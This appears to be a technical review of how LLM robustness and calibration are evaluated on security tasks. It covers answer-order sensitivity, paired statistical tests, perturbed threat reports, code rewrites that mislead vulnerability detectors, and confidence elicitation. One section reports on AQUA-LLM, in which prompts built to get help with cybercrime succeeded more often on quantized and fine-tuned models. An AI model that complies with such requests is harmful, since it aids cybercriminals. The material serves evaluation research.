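|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to position. The smallest model is clearly the most sensitive, but the pattern is weaker among the others. Averaged over the four prompts, the gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 4.4 for GPT-5.2 and 6.6 for Qwen3-235B. Asking the models to reason first helped most of them, but not GPT-5.2.

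The gaps were often larger in other languages, which matters to teams that read threat reports in those languages. Even when the models were asked to reason first, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic.

These gaps are differences in average accuracy, so they don't show changes that cancel out. Hanna and Feng measured the changes question by question. They rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position, and counted a question as flipped if any rotation changed the model's choice. They also calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across positions.

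| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | Variation between positions, in points | ARC-Challenge flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 30.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate whichever position the correct answer was in, but its flip rate, the share of questions on which its choice changed when the answer moved, was more than a fifth. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, the variation in accuracy between positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the flip rate hardly changed (53.3%).

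As with repeated runs, comparing four rotations gives a higher flip rate than comparing two. On a flipped question, three to six of the six pairs of rotations disagree, so GPT-4.1 mini's 20.3% flip rate corresponds to 10% to 20% for an average pair. Some of these flips may come from run-to-run variation.

Tests that report only the net effect of a shuffle have produced very different results. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found that shuffling changed two models' accuracy by less than one point, averaged over six medical datasets. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), where a question can have several correct options, all three tested models did worse after a shuffle, and Claude 3 Haiku's exact-match score fell by 24 points.

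More capable models can still be sensitive to order when the choice is close. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a machine learning paper and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so these successes were rarely lucky guesses. The same problem could arise when an analyst asks a model which of two vendor reports is more credible. The analyst can check by swapping the reports and asking again.

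Apart from MMLU's computer security questions, which make up 20 of Hanna and Feng's 1,140, none of these tests is about security. CyberMetric and CTIBench's multiple-choice questions have the same lettered format, so the same method can be used on them, but the flip rates may differ. In Hanna and Feng's results, all four models flipped less on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that were easier for them. A model that scores 96% on CyberMetric in two orders can have changed at most 8% of its answers. On a harder security set, a model could change many more.

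### Counting lost and gained answers

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 security questions correctly in the original option order and 150 after a shuffle. Matching the two runs question by question gives this table:

| | Right after the shuffle | Wrong after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 135 | 25 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 25 |

The model lost 25 right answers and gained 15, so its accuracy fell by five percentage points. But 40 answers, or 20% of the set, changed between right and wrong. The flip rate is between 20% and 32.5%, depending on how many answers changed from one wrong option to another.

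McNemar's test checks whether the net loss could be chance. It ignores the 160 questions whose result stayed the same, since they say nothing about the direction of change. If the shuffle made the model neither better nor worse, each of the 40 changed questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the expected split would be 20 to 20. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 15)² / 40 = 2.5.

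A value of at least 2.5 would occur by chance about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11). An exact calculation, which is safer with so few changes, gives about 15%. The usual 5% threshold requires a statistic of 3.84, so this test doesn't establish that the shuffle lowered accuracy. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about one, so a serious loss remains possible. The evaluator would need about 625 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point drop, assuming answers changed at the same rate.

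McNemar's test on right and wrong answers can't show whether the shuffle changed the model's choices, because the statistic is zero whenever the model gains as many right answers as it loses. The evaluator needs to compare the share of answers that change after the shuffle with the share that change when the unaltered questions are rerun.

Suppose that 46 of the 200 answers differ between the original run and the shuffled one (23%), and that 24 differ between the original run and an unaltered rerun (12%). Shuffling then accounts for about 11 percentage points of the flips. If 16 questions flipped in both comparisons, then 30 flipped only after the shuffle and 8 only in the rerun. McNemar's test works here too:

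(30 − 8)² / 38 ≈ 12.7, with p ≈ 0.0004.

In this example, the shuffle clearly changes which option the model picks, although there is no firm evidence that it lowers accuracy. The change in answers still matters to an analyst who relies on a single answer.

An evaluator who tests all six alterations makes six such comparisons. If none of the alterations had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26%. Hanna and Feng correct for this with Holm's method. With six tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6, the next smallest below 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

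### Typing errors and paraphrases in threat reports

Tests on longer security texts usually report only how much the score drops. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CyberTeam, a benchmark of 30 tasks built from 23 sources. The tasks cover an investigation from identifying the attackers to recommending a response, and the models tested include GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

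The researchers added two kinds of noise to the threat logs the models had to analyse. A program inserted and replaced pieces of text at random, and a paraphrasing model from 2020 reworded passages. Randomly inserting and deleting characters in 10% of the input lowered performance by less than 5% across the tasks, but paraphrasing lowered it much more.

The larger drop is weak evidence that the models can't handle rewording, because it includes both failures to understand rewording and answers that fit a text whose meaning has changed. Meng and colleagues describe their paraphraser as introducing "misleading or shifted context", so the right answer may have changed along with the text. For example, a log might show a user opening an attachment and the computer then contacting the attackers' server. If the paraphrase reverses the two events, a model that reconstructs the timeline correctly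 from the new text will be marked wrong.

Reviewing the paraphrases would separate the effect of new wording from the effect of paraphrases that change the right answer. Suppose a model is correct on 160 of 200 logs before paraphrasing and 120 after, a drop of 20 percentage points, and reviewers find that 30 of the paraphrases changed the right answer. If the model's score on those 30 fell from 26 to 2, its score on the other 170 fell from 134 to 118, a drop of only 9.4 points.

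Random character changes can also alter the answer, particularly when the task is to copy an address or domain exactly. An example log in the benchmark accidentally gives the same domain name two endings, ".net" in the text and ".cn" in the list of indicators below it. A firewall rule for one won't block the other. Such errors have less effect on the score when a summary is graded by its similarity in meaning to a reference, so the results for extraction and summary tasks are best kept separate.

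### Irrelevant and conflicting statements

Real reports often contain claims that point to different answers. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classifies model failures on threat intelligence tasks. Conflicting reports about an attack's context were the most common specific problem for general-purpose models, at 25.4%, compared with 18.8% for models specialised in security. The classification is based on observed failures, so it doesn't show how the same models would have done without the conflict.

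Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, tested this by altering the reports themselves. They used 31 reports from TRAM2, a public collection in which annotators marked sentences with ATT&CK techniques. The reports average 123 sentences, and the task is to list every technique that a report describes. Jin and Shin used a language model to help create three altered versions of the set and kept the original answer key for all of them:

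- **Conflicting statements:** analyst-style claims that link the same malware or group to techniques outside the key.
- **Mixed reports:** sentences from unrelated reports, chosen from those without a technique label.
- **Rewritten behaviour:** labelled sentences that still describe the same actions, but with fewer tool names and other telltale words.

Jin and Shin present these as attempts to mislead the software, but note that each also happens by accident. Analysts assign the wrong technique, data feeds merge reports about different incidents, and vendors use different terms for the same behaviour.

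They compared several models with their own system, ARBITRA, in which three small models, trained further for the task, each read the report and propose techniques. The system accepts any technique that all three propose. For each of the others, the models write arguments for and against, another model scores the arguments, and a formula combines the scores into a number from 0 to 1. The system accepts the technique if this number is at least 0.5. The table shows precision, as before, and recall, which is the share of the techniques in the key that the system found.

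| Version of the reports | ARBITRA precision | ARBITRA recall | GPT-5.5 precision | GPT-5.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.722 | 0.635 | 0.335 | 0.561 |
| Conflicting statements | 0.662 | 0.576 | 0.266 | 0.512 |
| Mixed reports | 0.657 | 0.551 | 0.278 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten behaviour | 0.696 | 0.545 | 0.320 | 0.511 |

Jin and Shin report that ARBITRA loses about half as much precision as GPT-5.5, 7% compared with 14%. These are percentages of each system's own starting score, and GPT-5.5 starts much lower. In absolute terms, ARBITRA loses slightly more precision on average, 5.0 points compared with 4.7. It also loses more recall, both in points (7.8 compared with 5.2) and relative to its starting score (12% compared with 9%). ARBITRA is still more accurate on every version, but only its smaller relative loss of precision suggests that it is more stable.

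Some of the smaller differences could be noise. Over five runs on the original reports, ARBITRA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a standard deviation of 0.015. If precision varies about as much, two runs on those reports could easily differ by 0.02, which is close to the 0.026 drop in precision on the rewritten reports. Each version contains the same 31 reports, so a fair test would compare the scores report by report and bootstrap an interval for the average difference.

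Jin and Shin describe no check that the answer key still fits the altered texts. In one TRAM2 report, the phrase "enticing users to open the attached malicious HTML file" supports the technique Spearphishing Attachment. If a rewrite says only that the attackers enticed users to open malicious content, a reader can no longer tell whether they sent an attachment or a link. A model that then leaves out the technique loses recall, even though its answer is reasonably cautious.

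The conflicting statements are harder to judge. If an inserted sentence says flatly that the malware records keystrokes, listing that technique is a fair reading of the report. It counts as an error only under a rule that claims need supporting detail. Telling both the model and the reviewers this rule would make the test fairer.

### Alarming language and severity scores

Bug bounty programmes pay people who report security flaws. They typically pay more for more severe flaws, which gives people a reason to describe the worst that could happen. CVSS, however, scores only the impact that the evidence supports, so alarming language shouldn't raise the score.

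In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to score 240 public vulnerability reports from the Huntr platform, each with a CVSS rating that the vendor and the reporter had agreed on. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B, but they also tested DeepSeek-R1. The best combination of model and prompt assigned the right severity level to 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium".

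The models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one scored 91% of them too high. With an example report in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

A closer look at four reports suggested some reasons. One described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files and mentioned that this could be used to plant login keys. The agreed rating for confidentiality loss is "none" because the flaw itself discloses no data. Every model that produced a usable rating chose "high", treating the possible next step as if it had happened. Models also tended to assume the worst when a report left out a detail, such as whether an attacker could reach the flaw over the network.

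In this main study, Feng and colleagues used the narratives as written, so no model scored the same flaw in both an alarming and a neutral version. The upward bias in the scores could therefore also come from the missing details, a general tendency to rate flaws as severe, or the labels. A model that tends to give high scores would get most low-severity reports wrong whatever their tone.

Feng and colleagues did change the reports' text in a small follow-up with four reports and two recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Another model rewrote each report as a form with separate fields for what the attacker gains, what the test showed and what the reporter claims. One report describes a website that lets users change their account's email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 inferred from the original report that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter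 never claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. It gave a score of 4.2 when it read the form instead.

The form changed much more than the tone, though, because it also listed the missing facts and left out the code that demonstrates the flaw. An earlier version, which stated that the reporter didn't claim an account takeover, resulted in a score of 2.4. The rewriter's choice of words moved the score by 1.8 points, nearly as much as the 1.9-point change from the original report to the final form. It isn't clear which score is best, since Huntr published 8.1 for this flaw and the National Vulnerability Database 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports.

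A direct test of tone would start with reports whose CVSS ratings several experts agree on. The evaluator would write a neutral and an alarming version of each, with the same facts about access, conditions and demonstrated impact, and have other experts rate both without knowing the purpose. The main result would be the average signed change in the model's score, because a flip rate can't show whether scores went up or down. A third version that changes a relevant fact, such as whether the attacker needs an account, would also help to catch a model that seems stable only because it gives every report the same score.

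### Robustness as resistance to harmful requests

Some security papers use the word "robustness" for a different property. *AQUA-LLM* (Gungor, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reported the accuracy and "adversarial robustness" of six small models. It measured accuracy with ordinary multiple-choice security questions, and robustness by counting how often the models responded harmfully to prompts designed to elicit help with cybercrime. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts and judged the responses.

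The result is the success rate of harmful prompts, so lower is better. It averaged 52% for the original models and 78% after quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. This suggests that the compressed models were less likely to refuse. Gungor and colleagues didn't compare answers to original and altered questions, so the result doesn't show whether paraphrasing a security question or reordering its options would change the models' answers.

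A model can answer security questions reliably without resisting harmful requests, and vice versa. A model that refuses every request would have a harmful success rate of zero but be useless for answering questions, while another might give the same correct answer to every version of a security question and still comply with harmful requests. *AQUA-LLM* reports that further training on security questions raised average accuracy from about 70% to between 97% and 99%, but harmful prompts then succeeded 76% to 84% of the time, more often than with the original models.

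## Changing code without changing what it does

A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit that changes a program's text but not its behaviour, such as renaming a variable. A function that was vulnerable before the edit is still vulnerable afterwards, so a model that judged it correctly should give the same answer. An evaluator can partly automate the check that behaviour is unchanged by running the program before and after the edit, whereas only human readers can confirm that a paraphrased report still means the same thing.

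Programmers often copy a function from another project and make small edits, such as renaming variables or turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop. These edits don't change what the code does, so any flaw in the original remains in the copy. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives this reuse of insecure code as one reason to test whether models still recognise a flaw after small changes.

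### A bounds check and its rewrites

The following C code copies `n` bytes of text into the buffer `out` and adds a zero byte to mark the end. The buffer has room for `cap` bytes.

```c
if (n > cap)
    return -1;
memcpy(out, in, n);
out[n] = '\0';
```

The check rejects text longer than the buffer, but it doesn't leave room for the zero byte. If `cap` and `n` are both 8, the text fills the buffer and the last line writes a ninth byte outside it. The condition should be `n >= cap`.

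An evaluator could reverse the comparison by writing `cap < n`, which means the same as `n > cap`. They could also negate the branch, which swaps the order of the two outcomes:

```c
if (n <= cap) {
    memcpy(out, in, n);
    out[n] = '\0';
} else return -1;
```

This edit is easy to get wrong, because the opposite of "greater than" is "less than or equal to". If the evaluator writes `n < cap` instead, the code looks almost the same but the flaw is gone. The table shows what each version does with a buffer of 8 bytes.

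| Version | 7 bytes of text | 8 bytes | 9 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Copies | Writes outside the buffer | Rejects |
| Reversed comparison, `cap < n` | Copies | Writes outside the buffer | Rejects |
| Negated branch, `n <= cap` | Copies | Writes outside the buffer | Rejects |
| Faulty negation, `n < cap` | Copies | Rejects | Rejects |
| Patched code, `n >= cap` | Copies | Rejects | Rejects |

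The faulty negation behaves exactly like the patch, so the right answer for it is "safe".

To confirm that a rewrite is equivalent, the evaluator first compiles both versions, which catches broken syntax but not a wrong condition. Running the project's tests on both versions catches more, but tests with 5 and 20 bytes of text would pass on all five versions. The evaluator therefore also needs an input that triggers the flaw, which here is 8 bytes of text. The evaluator runs both versions on that input with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that stops the program when it writes outside a buffer. Both should stop at the same point.

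A stronger check for the simplest edits is to compile both versions and compare the machine code. If it is identical, the two versions behave identically on that machine. Renaming a local variable usually passes this check. If the machine code differs, the check is inconclusive, because equivalent programs can compile differently.

Each common transformation has its own pitfalls:

| Transformation | Example | How it can change behaviour |
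|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `len` becomes `x1` | The new name is already in use, or other files call the function by its old name |
| Reversing a comparison | `a < b` becomes `b > a` | Both sides call functions, and the order of the calls matters |
| Negating a branch | The "if" and "else" parts swap places | The new condition isn't the exact opposite of the old one |
| Splitting a condition | `if (a && b)` becomes two nested checks | An "else" part now runs in only one of the two cases |
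| Converting a loop | `for` becomes `while` | A `continue` statement skips the step that increases the counter |
| Adding unused code | A block that never runs | The block turns out to be reachable |

Software can apply these rules to thousands of functions, but checking the results is harder. A function cut out of a large project rarely compiles on its own, so the evaluator has to put each rewrite back into the project and build it all. If that takes too long, they can check a random sample and report how many rewrites failed.

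### Misleading names in SecLLMHolmes

Some edits change a program's behaviour slightly but leave the flaw in place. For example, an evaluator might add a call to a function that cleans up user input, but leave the program using the original input. The code is still vulnerable, so the right answer is the same.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of edit in a test framework called SecLLMHolmes. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Google's PaLM2 and three sizes of CodeLlama. All eight are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

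The framework contains 228 pieces of code. 48 are handwritten examples and 30 come from real projects, with each group split evenly between vulnerable and patched code. The other 150 are edited versions of the handwritten examples. Of these, 84 have trivial edits of seven types, such as random names, extra spaces and unreachable code. The other 66 have edits of six types designed to mislead, such as naming an unsafe function "non_vulnerable".

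The table shows how many answers were right before the edit and wrong after it, totaled over three prompts. The PaLM2 column is for the chat-bison version.

| Edit | PaLM2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trivial edits | 19 of 252 | 12 of 252 |
| Variable renamed to a word associated with flaws, such as "buffer" | 3 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Safe function renamed "vulnerable" | 8 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Unsafe function renamed "non_vulnerable" | 20 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
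| Risky library function added but used safely | 0 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| Protective function added but without effect | 4 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Unsafe function hidden behind a safe function's name | 2 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The paper's abstract reports wrong answers in 26% and 17% of cases after names were changed or library functions were added. The first figure is for PaLM2 and the second is for GPT-4. Both appear to cover only the misleading edits, since the trivial ones caused wrong answers in only 7.5% of cases for PaLM2 and 4.8% for GPT-4.

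Even for the misleading edits, the lost answers are only 19% for PaLM2 (37 of 198) and 9% for GPT-4 (18 of 198). Ullah and colleagues also counted correct explanations that became wrong. Taking the larger of the two losses for each edit and prompt gives 26% and 17%, which match the published figures, so those figures may include faulty explanations. But the paper doesn't give the calculation, and the match could be a coincidence.

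GPT-4's explanations were less stable than its answers. When the researchers added a risky library function and used it safely, GPT-4 lost 3 of 36 correct answers but 14 correct explanations. An automatic procedure graded the explanations, and a manual check of 100 cases found that it had accepted 7 wrong explanations.

A model that loses a correct answer after a harmless edit may never have understood the code, as one of the handwritten examples shows. The program replaces special characters in a user's text with longer codes and reserves four bytes for each character. An ampersand becomes five characters (`&amp;`), so 31 ampersands need 155 bytes plus a zero byte, but the buffer holds only 129. PaLM2 correctly labeled the program vulnerable, then changed its answer when the researchers added some spaces. But its original explanation was already wrong, because it was that the text could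 be longer than 32 characters, which the program prevents.

The counts have other weaknesses. They include only losses, not wrong answers that became right. The totals also include questions that a model got wrong from the start, where it had no right answer to lose. All 12 of GPT-4's losses on trivial edits came from a single prompt, which asked it to work through the code as a security expert would. The researchers measured run-to-run variation for other prompts but not for this one, so some of the 12 losses may be due to that variation rather than the edits.

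### Four rewrites of 23,144 functions

Li and colleagues tested transformations on a much larger scale. They started with 23,144 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, the collection of labelled functions from real programs, and applied four of the rewrites described above: negating a branch, splitting a condition, converting a loop and reversing a comparison. This produced 48,182 new versions. Their study covers 18 models, but they ran this test only on some of those that had done well earlier.

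Negating a branch lowered performance by 15.8% on average, and splitting a condition lowered it by only 1.3%. The other two rewrites fell in between. If these figures refer to balanced accuracy, the study's main measure, the larger drop is serious. Balanced accuracy averages the share of vulnerable functions and the share of safe functions that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The study's small code models started at 72% to 78% after training on balanced data. A 15.8% drop would take a model from 75% to about 59% if the drop is in percentage points, or to about 63% if it is relative to the starting score.

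The researchers suggest that negating a branch lowers performance the most because it moves code around. A line that sets a variable may end up far from the line that uses it, making the connection harder to follow. Some of the models also read only the first 512 tokens of a function, so the move could push the flawed lines past that limit. This can't be the whole explanation, because UniXcoder, a small code model with the same limit, lost only 0.1% on average over the four rewrites. Li and colleagues attribute its stability to its original training, which taught it to treat altered versions of the same code as similar.

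The design may exaggerate or hide some of the effect. The program made a separate version for each place a rule fitted, so a function with 20 branches produced 20 negated versions, while a function without branches produced none. Functions with many branches therefore count far more after the rewrite than before it. If they are harder to judge, the score would drop even if the rewrite had no effect. Comparing each version with its own original, as in the paired analysis of reworded questions, would avoid this. The description of the method also doesn't mention compiling or testing the 48,182 versions, so some may behave differently from the originals.

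Even removing line breaks from the code lowered the performance of PDBERT, the best of the small models, by about 6.9%. PDBERT had been trained on code with its line breaks intact. Removing line breaks usually doesn't change how C code runs, but it can. A `//` comment ends at the line break, so without the break, the rest of the function becomes part of the comment.

### Accuracy and robustness in newer models

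The misleading edits from SecLLMHolmes still worked on models from 2024 and 2025. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security problems in AI tools for code, applied them to C and C++ functions from BigVul, another collection of real vulnerabilities. It tested six large language models and a version of UniXcoder trained on other BigVul functions.

Renaming functions to "vulnerable" or "non_vulnerable" misled all seven models, and so did adding protective functions that had no effect. Renaming variables and hiding unsafe functions behind safe names generally did not mislead them. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy for six of the models over the first four misleading edits in the SecLLMHolmes table, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as −20%.

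| Model | C functions | C++ functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −6.3% | +6.7% |
| UniXcoder | −2.5% | −6.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | −17.3% | −10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −17.4% | −19.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −21.7% | −20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −29.1% | −31.5% |

Wu and colleagues rank GPT-4o as the most robust of the seven models, but its accuracy on C++ rose after edits meant to mislead it. They explain that GPT-4o scored low on the original versions of the functions used for one of the edits. A model that already misses most flaws has few correct answers to lose, and a small gain is large in relative terms.

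They also found little correlation between a model's accuracy on unedited code and its robustness. It makes sense to measure the two separately, but seven models are too few to establish that they are unrelated, because a correlation across seven points must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The six large models also had similar F1 scores on unedited code (0.61 to 0.66), which leaves little variation to compare with robustness. UniXcoder, the seventh model, scored much higher (about 0.85) and ranked second for robustness. If anything, this suggests a positive relationship, although UniXcoder had the advantage of training on the same collection.

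All of these tests use a fixed list of edits, and an adversary who searches for the edit that fools a particular model could degrade its performance more than these tests do.

### Missed flaws and false alarms can cancel out

A transformation can make a model answer "vulnerable" more or less often without changing its accuracy. One transformation in the survey adds a risky library function but uses it safely. It made Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer "vulnerable" more often, and the other models less often. On a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, such a shift adds correct answers in one half and removes them in the other.

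*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) shows how much room there is to change code without changing what it does. Its system shortens code before judging it. One trained model writes a search query for a code analysis program, which extracts the lines that could affect a suspected flaw. A second model then judges only those lines. In one example, the extraction reduced a function from 85 lines to 18.

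On 80 functions from PrimeVul, the system found 18 of the 40 flaws and raised no false alarms. The second row of the table shows an invented result for transformed code.

| | Flaws found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result, original code | 18 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 45% | 72.5% |
| Invented result, edited code | 30 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 71% | 75% | 72.5% |

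In the invented result, 24 answers changed but accuracy stayed the same. A team using the system would still notice the change, because it would have 12 more real flaws to fix and 12 more false alarms to investigate.

A shift of this size is plausible, because the system's errors varied just as much between sets of unedited code. On SVEN, a set of functions from real security fixes, it found 95% of the flaws but also flagged about three-quarters of the safe functions, giving a precision of 56%. Lekssays and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, and SVEN's was much lower than PrimeVul's (0.334 compared with 0.594).

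The LLMxCPG paper reports that the system remains effective when the code's syntax changes. This seems plausible for edits such as adding unused code, which the extraction step should remove before the second model sees it. But on PrimeVul, precision started at 100% and could only stay the same or fall, while recall had plenty of room to rise. A stable overall score on that set could therefore hide an increase in false alarms offset by higher recall.

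When Li and colleagues replaced all variable names, parameter names and text strings with neutral labels such as VAR0 and STRING0, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws. Balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average. The researchers conclude that the models don't rely solely on names, although the net change could also be small if names helped the models find real flaws but also caused false alarms.

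Replacing the strings may have changed some of the right answers, too. In C, `scanf("%9s", name)` reads at most nine characters into a ten-byte buffer, while `scanf("%s", name)` reads any number and can overflow it. Replacing both format strings with STRING0 makes the safe call identical to the vulnerable one.

Reporting the results for vulnerable and safe functions separately keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. Each group gets its own count of correct answers lost and gained. A lost answer means a missed flaw in a vulnerable function and a false alarm in a safe one.

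### Patches that should change the answer

A model can pass a robustness test by always giving the same answer. When Li and colleagues asked CodeLlama-13B about 25,536 functions, it called all of them vulnerable, including the 24,890 that weren't. If it did the same with rewritten code, its flip rate would be zero.

The opposite bias, toward answering "safe", is harder to notice because most real functions are safe. The researchers trained a version of the small model CodeT5 on unbalanced data. It found only 2% of the flaws in the same functions but was still 97.4% accurate, close to the 97.5% it would have scored by answering "safe" every time.

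The evaluator can remedy this by adding a reverse test, in which a small edit removes the flaw and the model should change its answer. In the bounds check, replacing `n > cap` with `n >= cap` removes the flaw. The evaluator can confirm the patch with the same tools as before. The 8-byte text should no longer cause a write outside the buffer, and the program should handle all other inputs as it did before the edit.

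Patches from real projects need more care. Lekssays and colleagues point out that these patches often include unrelated cleanup, and Li and colleagues note that datasets can label harmless changed functions as vulnerable. If a patch changes five functions and only one had the flaw, the right answer for each of the other four is the same before and after the patch.

SecLLMHolmes includes both kinds of test, and the results for CodeLlama-34B show why both are needed. When asked a plain question about the code, the model kept all its right answers under the seven trivial edits. But on the two pairs of vulnerable and patched code that the researchers ran ten times at temperature 0, it was always right about the vulnerable version and wrong about the patched one. Misleading names affected its answers more than these patches did. When the researchers renamed unsafe functions "non_vulnerable", the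 model lost 9 of 12 right answers.

GPT-4 had the opposite problem on one of the two pairs. With the same plain question, the trivial edits never turned a right answer into a wrong one, but GPT-4 called both the vulnerable and the patched version of the ampersand program safe in all ten runs. It did much better when the prompt included worked examples of the same type of flaw. With the best prompts, it was right on 43 of the 48 handwritten examples. Its five errors affected at most five of the 24 pairs these examples form, so it judged both examples correctly in at least 19 pairs.

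A model can score far lower on complete pairs, where it must judge both functions correctly, than on single functions. LLMxCPG was 60% accurate on SVEN, where each of the 259 vulnerable functions has a safe counterpart. It labeled only about a quarter of the safe functions as safe, so it must have judged between about 20% and 25% of the pairs correctly.

A model can't distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version if the patch lies outside the text it reads. Li and colleagues examined 5,480 such pairs in PrimeVul and found that in 1,473 (27%), the two versions were identical up to the point where models with a 512-token limit stop reading. For those pairs, such a model receives the same input twice but is expected to give opposite answers. Evaluators should exclude these pairs when measuring how well the model recognises patches, but count them as failures when deciding whether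 to use it on functions of that length.

An evaluator can combine the two tests by extending PrimeVul's pair scoring to four versions of each function: the flawed code, the patched code and a rewrite of each. The model gets credit only if it judges all four correctly, so a model that guesses at random gets credit for one function in 16.

It also helps to compare the patch with a harmless edit of about the same size. Suppose a model changes its answer on 35 of 100 functions after the patch. If it also changes its answer on 30 of them after a comparison is reversed (`a < b` rewritten as `b > a`), most of its apparent success with patches may only be a reaction to the code looking different.

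## Obtaining a confidence figure from the model

Robustness tests need only a model's answers, but calibration tests also need a confidence figure for each answer. Several methods produce one, and they can give very different figures for the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by whether they need access to the model's internals and by how many responses the model has to generate. Limited access and the expense of generating responses often rule out some methods before an evaluator can compare their quality.

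### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model that returns text. The evaluator can ask for the number together with the answer or in a separate request afterwards.

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had a model write a program, then asked it in a separate request for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the code was secure, along with its reasons. They also asked for the probability that the code worked.

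The wording of such a question can make a well-calibrated model appear overconfident. The security question told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, which check whether it does its job. But the researchers counted a program as secure only if it passed those tests and also resisted attack. About 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed the tests, and 14% both passed and resisted attack. If the programs that failed the tests were otherwise as secure as those that passed, perfectly calibrated answers to the question would average 39% (14/36). The researchers would compare this with 14%, so the model would appear overconfident by 25 percentage points.

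In 2024, Bhusal and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 and Llama3-70B, both now obsolete, to state their confidence when answering security questions. They used SECURE's multiple-choice questions about types of software weakness and requested an answer and a probability in the same reply. They did this at five temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0 and averaged the stated probabilities. Then they sorted the answers into five groups by confidence and plotted each group's accuracy.

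Accuracy fell as stated confidence fell, most clearly in the lowest groups, so the confidence figures were somewhat informative. ChatGPT-4 stated higher confidence than Llama3-70B, although it scored slightly lower on these questions in the main test (89.6% compared with 90.4%). Higher stated confidence is therefore poor evidence that one model is more accurate than another. The researchers published the plot but did not report a calibration error, so the result is hard to compare with later ones.

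Averaging confidence over several runs can also mislead when the answers differ. If a model picks option B three times at 90% confidence and option C twice at 60%, the average is 78%, which doesn't represent its confidence in either option. Keeping each confidence figure with its answer is safer.

Stating confidence in the same reply as the answer adds only a few output tokens. A separate request means sending the material again, which would add about 4,000 tokens per report for the threat reports that Mezzi and colleagues used. When stated confidence is wrong, it is usually too high. Siddiq and colleagues also warn that a stated number may reflect habits of language instead of real uncertainty.

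### Multiplying token probabilities

Some providers return the probability of each token along with the text, usually as a logarithm. Since each probability takes the earlier tokens as given, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This costs almost nothing extra, because the model has already computed the numbers while writing.

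Mezzi and colleagues applied this to answers in JSON, a format that puts each piece of information, such as the attacker group or the CVEs, in its own labelled field. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each field to get a separate confidence figure for that field. The figure can therefore be high for the attacker group and low for the CVEs in the same answer.

However, every factor below 1 lowers the product, so longer fields tend to get lower confidence. In the table, each token has an assumed probability of 0.98, and the token counts are only examples.

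| Field | Tokens | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One group name | 3 | 0.94 |
| One CVE | 10 | 0.82 |
| Three CVEs | 30 | 0.55 |

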